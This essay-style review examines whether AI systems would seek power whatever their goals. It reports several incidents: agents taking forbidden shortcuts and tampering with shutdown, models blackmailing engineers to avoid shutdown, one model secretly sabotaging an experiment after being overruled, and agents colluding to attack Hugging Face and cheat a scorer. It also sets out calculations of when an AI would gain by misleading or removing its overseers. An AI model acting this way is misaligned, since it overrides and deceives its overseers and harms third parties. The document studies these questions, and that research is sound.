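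He doubts that training will go this badly wrong. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that language models understand instructions much better than the crude maximizers in older examples. But an AI can understand what people object to without sharing the objection. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would also have good reason to give reassuring answers while it still depended on people.

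Besides Dreamland, Thorstad has two objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem in the catastrophe argument. One is that the theorem is about the wrong step. If an AI were already trying to take power from humanity, its tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop it, but not why it would try. The theorem's definition of power doesn't explain this either, because it defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an AI that wants to save the whales has a use for more of that too.

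A defender could reply that an AI can't be safe from shutdown while people are able to shut it down, so avoiding shutdown means taking at least some power from them. This is reasonable, but how much power the AI would have to take depends on the circumstances. Hiding a spare copy on a rented server might be enough. Agents can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anything the others suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, which seems true of people and an AI that wants to fill the oceans with squid.

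Finally, Thorstad objects that shuffling an agent's values tells us almost nothing about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the ways to rank these four acts put a crime first, the same fraction that favored staying on in the example above. That doesn't mean Thorstad was lucky not to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't choose among the rankings at random. Likewise, an AI with reasonable training and some capacity for moral learning might reliably prefer being switched off to harming humanity.

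As with the hundred goals, this is a strong objection to treating a count as a probability. Tarsney argues more modestly that if agents with most goals would seek power by default, and developers can't be sure before deployment that training has removed this tendency, they shouldn't be extremely confident that a particular AI is free of it. He adds that even a 50% chance of such tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't try to show that alignment is difficult, so the argument still needs evidence about training.

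### The cost of a human veto

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, offers an argument that doesn't require any assumptions about how likely different goals are. As long as people can stop an AI or change its goal, there is some chance that they will. Suppose the AI's goal takes time to achieve and requires the AI to keep running with the same goal. If X is how much of the goal it would expect to achieve with no risk of interference, v is the probability that people intervene, and L is how much it expects to lose if they do, then it expects to achieve only

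*X − v × L*

Anything that lowers v would therefore help the AI, if nothing else changes. Clark uses this argument to answer Gallow, whose results depend on drawing desires at random. Clark concedes that the argument shows only the direction of the incentive. How strong the incentive is and whether the AI will act on it are separate questions, as they are for Thorstad.

To act on it, the AI could make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or remove them. It could also simply comply and accept the risk. Clark compares each of the other responses with compliance by calculating

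*net gain = q × Δ − c − p × (D − vL)*

The response succeeds with probability q, in which case the AI recovers Δ of its expected loss. The AI loses c by attempting the response. With probability p, the response backfires and provokes an intervention, and the AI loses D instead of its original expected loss, vL.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that X is 100 points and people have a 10% chance of intervening, in which case the AI loses 80 points. Its expected loss is 8 points. If the AI tries to influence its overseers, it loses 1 point, has a 50% chance of recovering 4 points, and has a 5% chance of provoking an intervention that loses it 90 points. Because the AI already expects to lose 8 points, this last risk adds 5% of 82, or 4.1 points, to its expected loss. The net gain is 2 − 1 − 4.1, or −3.1 points, so the AI should comply. If better concealment lowered the chance of provoking an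 intervention to 1%, the net gain would be about 0.2 points, and influence would be slightly better than compliance. Removing humanity would be far worse for an AI that relied on people for electricity and repairs. If that support was worth 30 points, even a successful attempt would save 8 points and lose 30.

Clark's argument applies only to an agent whose goal is "settled", meaning that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An AI that expected people to catch its mistakes might welcome oversight even if it was certain about what it wanted. Special knowledge matters again here, because an AI that knows little about how to achieve its goal will make more mistakes for people to catch. Suppose that the squid AI gains 30 points when an intervention stops a mistake about squid, and loses 80 when an intervention stops the squid project. The AI would be better off with the veto if more than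 about 73% of interventions stopped mistakes.

That would require overseers who knew about squid and wanted the AI to succeed. The managers of the steel mill would be more likely to send it back to making steel. So an AI that knows little about its goal can be more willing to accept oversight, but mainly when its overseers know more about the goal and would be happy for the AI to achieve it. An AI with a badly misaligned goal can't expect much such help.

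### Goals for which more power adds little

An impatient AI has little use for power that takes time to acquire. Suppose the paperclip maximizer at the steel mill could spend 30 days building a second mill, making nothing in the meantime, and then produce twice as many paperclips a day forever. This is worthwhile only if 2 × γ³⁰ is greater than 1, where γ is how much it values a paperclip made tomorrow compared with one made today. The break-even value of γ is about 0.977, so an AI that discounted the future by more than about 2.3% a day would be better off making paperclips with the mill it had. It might still take any power that was available immediately.

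A limit on what counts as success can have a similar effect. If the AI wanted 10 million paperclips and saw no value in any more, a second mill would add nothing once the AI was certain to make 10 million with the first. Before then, the second mill might be useful as insurance. But if the AI already had a 95% chance of success, even perfect insurance could add only 5 percentage points. If a failed attempt to seize more resources left the AI with no chance of success, then under the rule for preparation given earlier, the attempt would have to work more than 95% of the time to be worth making.

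A bounded goal offers this protection only if the AI knows how to achieve it. An expert could perhaps keep ten squid alive with one good tank. An AI that knows nothing about squid and has a 1% chance of success could raise that chance by up to 99 percentage points, and resources for research might provide much of that increase. Once it had learned to keep ten squid alive, it would have little further use for power, whereas an AI that wanted as many squid as possible could use the same knowledge to turn more power into more squid.

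Other values can also outweigh the benefits of power, as they do for Thorstad and the bank, but this depends on how much each is worth. Suppose an AI loses 100 points if humanity loses control of its future. If squid can never be worth more than 10 points to it in total, no number of squid would justify taking over. If every million squid are worth one point, without limit, the AI's concern for people would protect them only until it could produce more than 100 million squid by taking over. The safest combination is a limit on the value of everything else and a large penalty for taking control from people.

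A goal consisting entirely of human welfare seems safer still, since an AI can't promote the welfare of people it has removed. Clark argues that such a goal would protect people's lives better than their control over the AI. The AI could keep everyone healthy and comfortable while making sure nobody ever used the off switch, for example by misleading the few people in charge of it. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, and misleading the overseers harms only them, that harm is tiny compared with the total.

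Clark calculates how many overseers it would take for this harm to deter the AI. Under simplifying assumptions, overseers must make up at least as large a share of the population as the share of the goal that the AI would gain by misleading them. If it would gain 1% in a world of 8 billion people, at least 80 million would have to be overseers.

This result could be avoided in several ways. The AI's goal might forbid it to mislead even one overseer, whatever the benefits. Its definition of welfare might count everyone as worse off when they are subject to a power they can't control. It might expect oversight to correct its mistakes. Or people might already trust it so much, for good reasons, that they would almost never intervene, so it would have almost nothing to gain. If none of these conditions holds, the AI might still be an exception to Carlsmith's premise that losing control would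 be a catastrophe, since the people living under it could be very well off. But many people would find such an AI unacceptable, in which case promoting human welfare, defined this way, would not count as an aligned goal.

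## What current AI agents do when pursuing different tasks

Researchers can test the predictions of the theoretical case for generic subgoals on AI agents, meaning language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The ideal experiment would change nothing at the steel mill except the AI's final goal. If AIs whose goals involved steel, squid and footbridges all tried to get the same forbidden resources, such as another department's money, that would support the reply. A companion experiment would keep the goal the same and remove knowledge, for example by deleting the mill's only book about squid. If the AI still tried to get the money, or did so more often, an AI's ignorance about its goal would provide little reassurance.

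Evidence of roughly these two kinds now exists, but it needs careful reading. An agent that takes money against the rules may have worked out that the money would help. It may also have done so for other reasons, and each explanation implies that something different should change its behavior:

| Explanation | What should make a difference |
|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Whether the act would help with the task |
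| A habit from training | Whether training rewarded similar acts |
| Role-play | Whether the situation reads like a story about a dangerous AI |
| Ambiguous instructions | How clearly someone has forbidden the act |

The explanations can overlap. For example, an AI might pick up a habit in training because the act was useful there.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) examines when agents break rules in fairly realistic conditions. It tests ten models on seven computer tasks of the kind a company might give a remote assistant. In one, the agent has to stop a service from running out of cloud credits. It can scale the service down or request an extension, but it can also move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shuts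 down, and it can tamper with the shutdown.

Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows how many of the 210 runs of each version used the shortcut.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
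| Baseline with a vague rule instead of a clear one | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential wording | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate at which agents took the shortcut from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling agents that success was critical had no effect.

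Ambiguous instructions explain part of the behavior, since a vague rule produced ten more cases than a clear one. They can't explain the 37 cases, because the rule there was as clear as in the baseline. But they do seem to explain much of a 2025 finding that models solving simple math problems often sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. A follow-up analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, which Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite, traced much of the sabotage to unclear instructions and the exact wording of the prompt.

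The logs also suggest that most of the agents had seen the rules. In a review of the 86 cases, AI models judged that 83 really were shortcuts aimed at completing the task. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant limits before it acted. (Opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it.)

This pattern fits instrumental reasoning, but it also fits a simple habit of trying something else when the usual route fails. An agent with that habit would take more shortcuts when the official route was blocked and would have little reason to take a shortcut that didn't help. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. An agent trying not to get caught would presumably behave better under monitoring. These agents didn't, although the counts (4 cases and 6) are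 too small to compare with confidence.

The results only weakly support the idea that agents use the same means whatever the task. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the cases, taking the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Each task also had its own rules, tools and shortcut, so the differences between tasks may have little to do with their goals.

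How an agent behaves seems to depend a great deal on what it will accept as an end to the task. In one blocked version of the cloud task, two models had done everything the rules allowed and were still 500 credits short. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 moved the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. A better permitted option can therefore keep an agent from taking a forbidden one, as it did for the squid AI that chose permitted research over force.

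None of this tests how models behave when they lack the knowledge a task requires. The models completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open, so they still knew how to do them when that permitted route was blocked.

### Goals in the prompt and stories about AI

*SchemeArena* (2026) comes closer to changing the goal while keeping the situation fixed. It compares agents under four conditions: no special goal or pressure, pressure alone, an explicit long-term goal alone, and both together. Adding the goal sharply raised the rate of scheming (pursuing the goal covertly). It reached 81% and 79% in two versions of Qwen3, 76% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% in OpenAI's o1.

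These are old models, and the test measures different behavior from *Instrumental Choices*, so the difference between 81% and 5.1% doesn't show how much agents have improved. The test also compares agents that have a long-term goal with agents that don't. It shows that an explicit goal can trigger harmful behavior, but not that an agent told to care about squid would choose the same means as one told to care about steel.

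Giving an AI an overriding goal and a chance to do something terrible for it might also make the situation read like science fiction. Anthropic has evidence that this matters. In 2025 it published a test of "agentic misalignment" that put models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas. The models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later investigated why Claude 4 had done this. They considered whether some part of its training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat. In a dilemma where it could use tools, the model fell back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave, including stories in which they behave badly.

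In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage would work, so instrumental reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Training on invented stories about admirable AIs also reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Misbehavior became rarer during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. This is evidence against the idea that rewards had taught the model to misbehave.

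The 2025 blackmail rates are out of date. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports perfect scores on the test for its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, so their scores are poor evidence of how they behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The later models' scores are therefore more reassuring.

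### How the behavior changes during training

If training gradually built a habit of seeking power, or if power-seeking came with greater ability, harmful answers should become more common as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on 16 successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Each version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another AI model judged whether the answers showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

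| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. The rate rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting value, which fits neither simple prediction. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behavior to the reasoning that earns rewards, rather than create an open-ended pressure to seek power. In a larger model from the same family, the rate started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

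The size of these changes is uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The test also capped the length of answers, so if later versions reasoned longer, some of the decline could come from answers being cut off. And a model that writes about evading shutdown would not necessarily do it.

### Harm that doesn't serve the task

Agents can also do harm without gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models in a fictional AI laboratory whose team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent found records showing that it had objected to the plan and that the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Only one other model, Kimi K2.6,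 interfered secretly, in a single run.

Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, but here it interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, telling the team each time. A model's perfect record on one set of tasks can therefore poorly predict its behavior on others.

These agents were resisting their assigned task because they objected to it, so the results don't support the claim that harmful means help with almost any goal. The results instead illustrate how harm might come from something specific an AI cares about. Role-play is also hard to rule out, because the agent learned about its own objections from a file of invented messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test, though it was only slightly more likely to act secretly in those runs. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios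 that would produce bad behavior, and they warn against using the rates to rank models.

### The July 2026 incident

A July 2026 incident involving real systems more closely resembles the squid AI's predicament. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The evaluation organization METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

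The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received one of these. These agents soon knew how to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. They didn't know how the scorer worked and hoped to find out from material on Hugging Face.

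They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI wasn't using the check they feared. It was as if the squid AI had broken into a government office to learn how inspectors count squid when no inspection was planned. Lacking knowledge can lead an AI to do harm even when that knowledge would be useless to it.

METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 sought shared computing infrastructure or login credentials. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. This differs from The Decoder's earlier report, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. An AI model sorted the motives, and METR didn't have time to check its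 work closely.

Ambiguous instructions don't explain this behavior well. The instructions allowed only one way to complete each task, and agents often wrote that the attack was not part of it. One agent explained why it went ahead anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Instrumental reasoning fits much better, because the agents explicitly connected the attack to passing the test. METR notes that many had no clear idea how it would help and hoped to come across something useful. If the reply about generic subgoals is right, an agent can want information and computers before it knows what to do with them. But an agent that habitually collects whatever it can reach would also have trouble explaining why.

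The agents' training could have given them such habits. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and one researcher told METR that training had taught agents to cooperate with each other in certain cases. Cooperation mattered a lot in the attack, which more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined. METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behavior, so it can't show how much came from habit and how much from fresh reasoning.

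The agents did less to keep themselves running than the standard argument might suggest. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own attempt because the results would help the others. A few reasoned that they had already lost their chance of passing. This is compatible with the theory if an agent's goal is for the group to succeed, just as a squid AI might accept shutdown if a better squid keeper took over. It would be odd for an agent whose only goal was its own score and that could still pass.

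The agents also didn't appear to want power over people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put great effort into hiding evidence of cheating, but they wanted to fool the automated scorer. People at Hugging Face still had to deal with the attack.

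### Assigned tasks and final goals

An agent's assigned task may be very different from its final goal. An agent that moves cloud credits to keep a service running probably doesn't value the service for its own sake. It may be trying to follow instructions or get a high score, or it may have no stable final goal at all. Changing the task might therefore change only a subgoal.

That would make the results weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had many different tasks, but nearly all were copies of one model with the same training, and all were trying to pass. They may be closer to one example of an agent seeking resources than to 700. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make a similar point about their own test: showing that an act helped with a task doesn't establish that agents with different final goals would converge on it.

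A model's behavior can also vary widely in the same situation. In another scenario, Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 work for the founder of a failing startup who was concealing a payment to himself. In one run it helped him mislead investors, in another it refused to send them a false figure, and in a third it went against his wishes and warned them. It would be hard to infer from these runs what long-term goals, if any, GPT-5.5 has.

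These results also cover only short periods. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* had at most 30 minutes of working time, and even the July agents had only days. Whether power is worth acquiring depends heavily on an agent's patience, so these agents might behave very differently if their goals stretched over years. We would also expect Bostrom's pi-calculating AI to behave well over a short period while it still needed people. Finally, an agent that never took the shortcut in testing might still take it occasionally. An agent that took it 2% of the time would have about a 3% chance of getting through 168 runs without doing so.

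*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that it would take considerably more evidence than experiments have provided to support the claim that AIs will resist shutdown with catastrophic results.

Researchers could get some of that evidence by giving the same agent the same task with and without the manual it needs, keeping the rules and the official route the same, and counting how often it takes resources it isn't allowed to use. Testing different final goals would be harder. They would have to train copies of a model to pursue different final goals, then find a way to confirm that each copy was pursuing the intended goal and not just a good score.

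## Whether an aligned goal costs more to represent and to act on

Most of the example goals that need special knowledge have been odd ones, such as maximizing squid. But the goals people would most like an AI to have may need more special knowledge than maximizing squid does. If so, this need would handicap aligned AIs more than misaligned ones, which would strengthen the argument for catastrophe.

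Christiano raised this worry in the comments on Arbital, where he suggested that human values were more likely than paperclips to be an exception to the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky had given the thesis a probability of 99%, and they first had to agree on what would count as a failure. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and be about equally good at technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap in efficiency must shrink toward zero as agents become more sophisticated. Even if 50% efficiency were enough, Christiano would have called the thesis very likely, but not 99% likely.

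He suggested three mechanisms that could make it fail. One is competition among an agent's internal processes, which would favor agents that simply want influence. Another is that some useful ways of learning may only work for goals defined by what an agent perceives. The AI at the steel mill could easily learn to keep the reading on a dial high, because the dial gives it a number to learn from at every moment. Wanting the steel to exist, whatever the dial reads, might use up a constant share of its resources. This mechanism would handicap a paperclip maximizer as much as an AI that cared about people, and would favor AIs that cared only about what they perceive.

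Finally, a goal may have to shape an agent's behavior at every level. If a goal takes up a billionth of an agent's storage, no smaller part of the agent can hold a copy of it. A more complicated goal needs larger parts, so it can guide less of the agent's detailed behavior. An agent can refer to a complicated goal indirectly, as in Christiano's example of wanting whatever is written in an envelope, but even the reference may be longer than the simplest goals.

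Christiano put less weight on these examples than on how little anyone understands the subject. He thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was about agents with unlimited computing power, which gives no evidence about efficiency.

### Knowing what people value, wanting it and doing it

An AI might not know what people value. It might know but have a different goal. Or it might have the right goal but be bad at achieving it. An aligned goal could be harder than other goals to learn, to adopt, or to achieve, and being easy in one of these ways doesn't mean it is easy in the others.

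A dispute in 2023 concerned the difference between knowing what people value and wanting it. Yudkowsky had once used a story about a genie to illustrate how hard it is to specify human values. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center, and the genie can grant this wish in ways that kill her, because the wish leaves out almost everything the person cares about. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, pointed out that the language model GPT-4 would not make this mistake. It could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and anyone could get its judgments by asking. Barnett concluded that one part of alignment, producing a usable function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, was turning out to be easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, had expected.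 He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it scored highly, or that MIRI had expected advanced AIs to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences, and that GPT-4's good predictions didn't help much with that. Others thought the predictions might help, because a very short piece of code can now make an AI ask a language model what is good. A defender of MIRI's position answered that an equally short piece of code could make the AI dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. But a language model inside the AI could answer faster than a stranger who knows nothing about the decision, and it could use the AI's whole understanding of the situation.

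Barnett was right that, in ordinary cases, an AI's general world model already includes most of the knowledge an aligned goal needs. The squid AI has to discover what squid need because nobody has written it down, but people have written a great deal about what they value, and models have been learning from it since well before GPT-4. Yudkowsky was also right that this doesn't determine what the AI wants.

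Small models sometimes act against their own judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gave models 248 scenarios, each in two separate calls. In one call the model judged what somebody else should do, and in the other it chose in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital will get a bonus that protects three jobs if its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, judged that Dana, who enters the figure, should enter 38. When the model was in Dana's place, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts. It did what it had judged to be wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, and less often in matching scenarios without the pressure.

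The comparison isn't quite even, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. Haste may explain part of the gap, since the model's choices came closer to its judgments when it reasoned about the stakes before acting. But haste doesn't explain why pressure widened the gap, because the model answered just as quickly without pressure.

The most useful comparison is between two models built from the same Llama 3.1 weights. Meta's version acted against its own judgment, while Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained differently, showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. Because both started with the same knowledge, the difference came from the later training. This suggests that a model can learn to act on what it knows without needing a new world model. But the test had models choose from a short list of options, which is much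 easier than working alone for days. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they work as autonomous agents.

### How much space a goal takes up

If two AIs have the same world model, it may take very little to give them different goals. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in a 2022 talk titled *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, divides a model into a world model, a procedure for planning, and an objective. To do well in a demanding environment, any model needs roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so the difference in complexity comes almost entirely from the objective:

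*complexity of a model = world model + planning procedure + goal*

Complexity here means roughly the length of the code needed to write the model down, not the effort the model needs to achieve its goal. Hubinger used the sum to argue about a separate question, which goals training selects, but we can also use it to estimate how much more space an aligned goal would take up.

Carlsmith makes two such estimates in *Simplicity arguments*. The cruder one assumes that the part of the model containing the goal, the "goal slot", must hold a full copy of any concept the goal involves. He considers a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If at most 1% of them store concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up at most a million parameters on average. Leaving honesty out of the goal would therefore save about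 a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even that is probably far too high, because the model doesn't need a second copy. An AI that only pretends to be honest still has to know what honesty is. Making it pursue honesty adds only the complexity of turning a concept it already has into a goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address. At one parameter per bit, making an average concept the goal would take at most 50 more parameters than using the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

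A goal that points to a complicated concept may not take more memory to represent than one that points to a simple concept. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but a model that knows both could have a goal that amounts to "go for that" in either case. The *wabi-sabi* goal would take more memory if the model gave simpler concepts shorter addresses. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is number 15 on a list of concepts and *wabi-sabi* is number 125,355. These numbers have 4 and 17 binary digits, so pointing to *wabi-sabi* would take 13 more bits.

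Describing what people value takes more than one concept. Suppose an aligned goal needed a list of 1,000 concepts, each with a 50-bit address and a 20-bit number for how much it matters. The list would take up 70,000 bits, a little under 9 kilobytes. This is 1,400 times as long as the address of one average concept, but still negligible in a model with a trillion parameters.

Experiments on real models have found that small changes can redirect a lot of ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then ask how much shorter the program can be if it has access to a trained model:

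*information the model contains about a task = length without the model − length with the model*

Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones that work, which give an upper limit on its length. The tasks were solving math problems, translating and following instructions. With access to a pretrained model, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of them, but getting the model's best performance could take megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level.

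In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change. They trained only 13 parameters and got a version of the model Qwen2.5 to solve 91% of a standard set of grade-school math problems. Those parameters took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is not far from Carlsmith's 50. They needed reinforcement learning to do this, because training on example answers took changes 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance.

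These experiments support Carlsmith's guess that pointing takes little information, but they are about skills, and giving a model a skill it almost has is different from giving it a final goal. They also depend on being able to score the model's output. A program can check the answer to a math problem, but nobody has a reliable way to score whether a very capable AI is pursuing something people would find acceptable. And Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, not the data and computation needed to find it. A short program can still be hard to find. A 50-bit address takes up almost no space, but there are about a quadrillion possible 50-bit addresses.

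### Pointing at the wrong thing

Carlsmith himself doubts that we should rely on the picture of a goal slot. A real network's goal may not be stored in one place but spread across many habits and associations, all of which would have to change to change the goal. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers some evidence that values differ in how easily they change. It sorts the values of small open models into four levels by how much intervention it takes to change them, from those that respond to a prompt to those that change only with large-scale retraining. Power and tradition were in the top two levels for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The measurements come from models' answers to questions about values, so they may reflect how models describe themselves more than what they would pursue. But they count against assuming that every value takes the same 50 bits.

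The estimates also assume that the model already has the right concept. Hubinger gives the example of a duckling that has to learn to care about its mother. The duckling uses a simple pointer to her, the first thing it sees, rather than an inborn detailed picture. This usually works, but a duckling that first sees a person will follow the person. Learning more about ducks doesn't correct the mistake, because the duckling still cares about the first thing it saw. An AI could similarly end up caring about whatever instructions a particular computer stores for it, or about whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. Each of these goals is simple to point to, and in most situations each leads to the same behavior as the goal the AI's developers intended.

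Reblitz-Richardson's models illustrate the problem on a small scale. In a separate set of scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, thinking before acting still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B toward following the rule. Someone who had tested the models only in scenarios where the rule protected people could have concluded that thinking made the models kinder.

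Yudkowsky has a more basic doubt about whether models learn the right concepts at all. In the 2023 dispute he argued that the first very powerful AIs should aim at something like corrigibility (roughly, letting people correct them or switch them off), or at having little effect on anything outside their task, rather than at human morality as such. He thought models wouldn't learn these concepts from human text, because people don't have values like that. A commenter replied that people do discuss these concepts. Alignment researchers certainly do, and models now learn from their writing. The ordinary idea of continuing to do what someone asks is also fairly close to corrigibility. But a model could understand the discussion well and still have only a rough idea of what corrigibility means for an AI far more capable than anyone taking part in it.

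Specifying which version of a concept a goal uses adds little to the goal's length. If a model had 1,024 slightly different concepts of what people value, picking one out would take only 10 more bits. It is harder for developers to know which version they want and to make sure they get it, because most of the versions give the same result in every case the developers can test.

The goal of maximizing contented beings could be harder because the AI may not have a finished concept to pick. If it hasn't settled which beings have feelings, it can point to "whatever feelings turn out to be", as in Christiano's envelope. The goal would then be short, but the AI would still have a lot to learn. Carlsmith deliberately leaves this later learning out of his estimates, noting that he is asking what it takes to aim at something, not to achieve it.

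### The price of acting on an aligned goal

In an article on Arbital, Yudkowsky supposes that acting on an aligned goal takes 5% more computation, because the AI has to keep checking that its plans don't conflict with what people care about. He wouldn't expect the AI to skip these checks to save computation. Suppose it is building helpers to gather resources. Helpers that simply hoard would take 5% less to run, but they would never give the resources back. An AI that cares about people would see that those helpers are worse than useless and would build the better ones.

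This answers the objection that efficiency would force an aligned AI to betray its own goal, but it doesn't show that the figure is really 5%. The true figure could depend on how hard the checks are. An AI that wants only squid can gather resources first and learn about squid later, because it doesn't care what happens to anyone else. An aligned AI can also put off learning exactly what it should do with the resources, but it has to know from the start how to gather them without doing harm. The general knowledge that is enough for gathering resources isn't always enough for that. For example, the AI has to know whether a new factory would poison a river, and perhaps whether any of the programs it runs can suffer.

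An aligned AI will also reject some plans after checking them. At the steel mill, it might find that the fastest way to get money is to cheat a supplier. The 5% measures only computation, so it leaves out what the AI loses by not cheating. That loss depends partly on what other people do. If suppliers audit their accounts and courts punish fraud, the best dishonest plan may be little better than the best honest one, or worse.

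Training a model to be safer sometimes makes it worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. It also cites Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples and found that the set that made the model safer also reduced its ability more. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable result of safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious about the evidence and recommends measuring safety and ability together in each case, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

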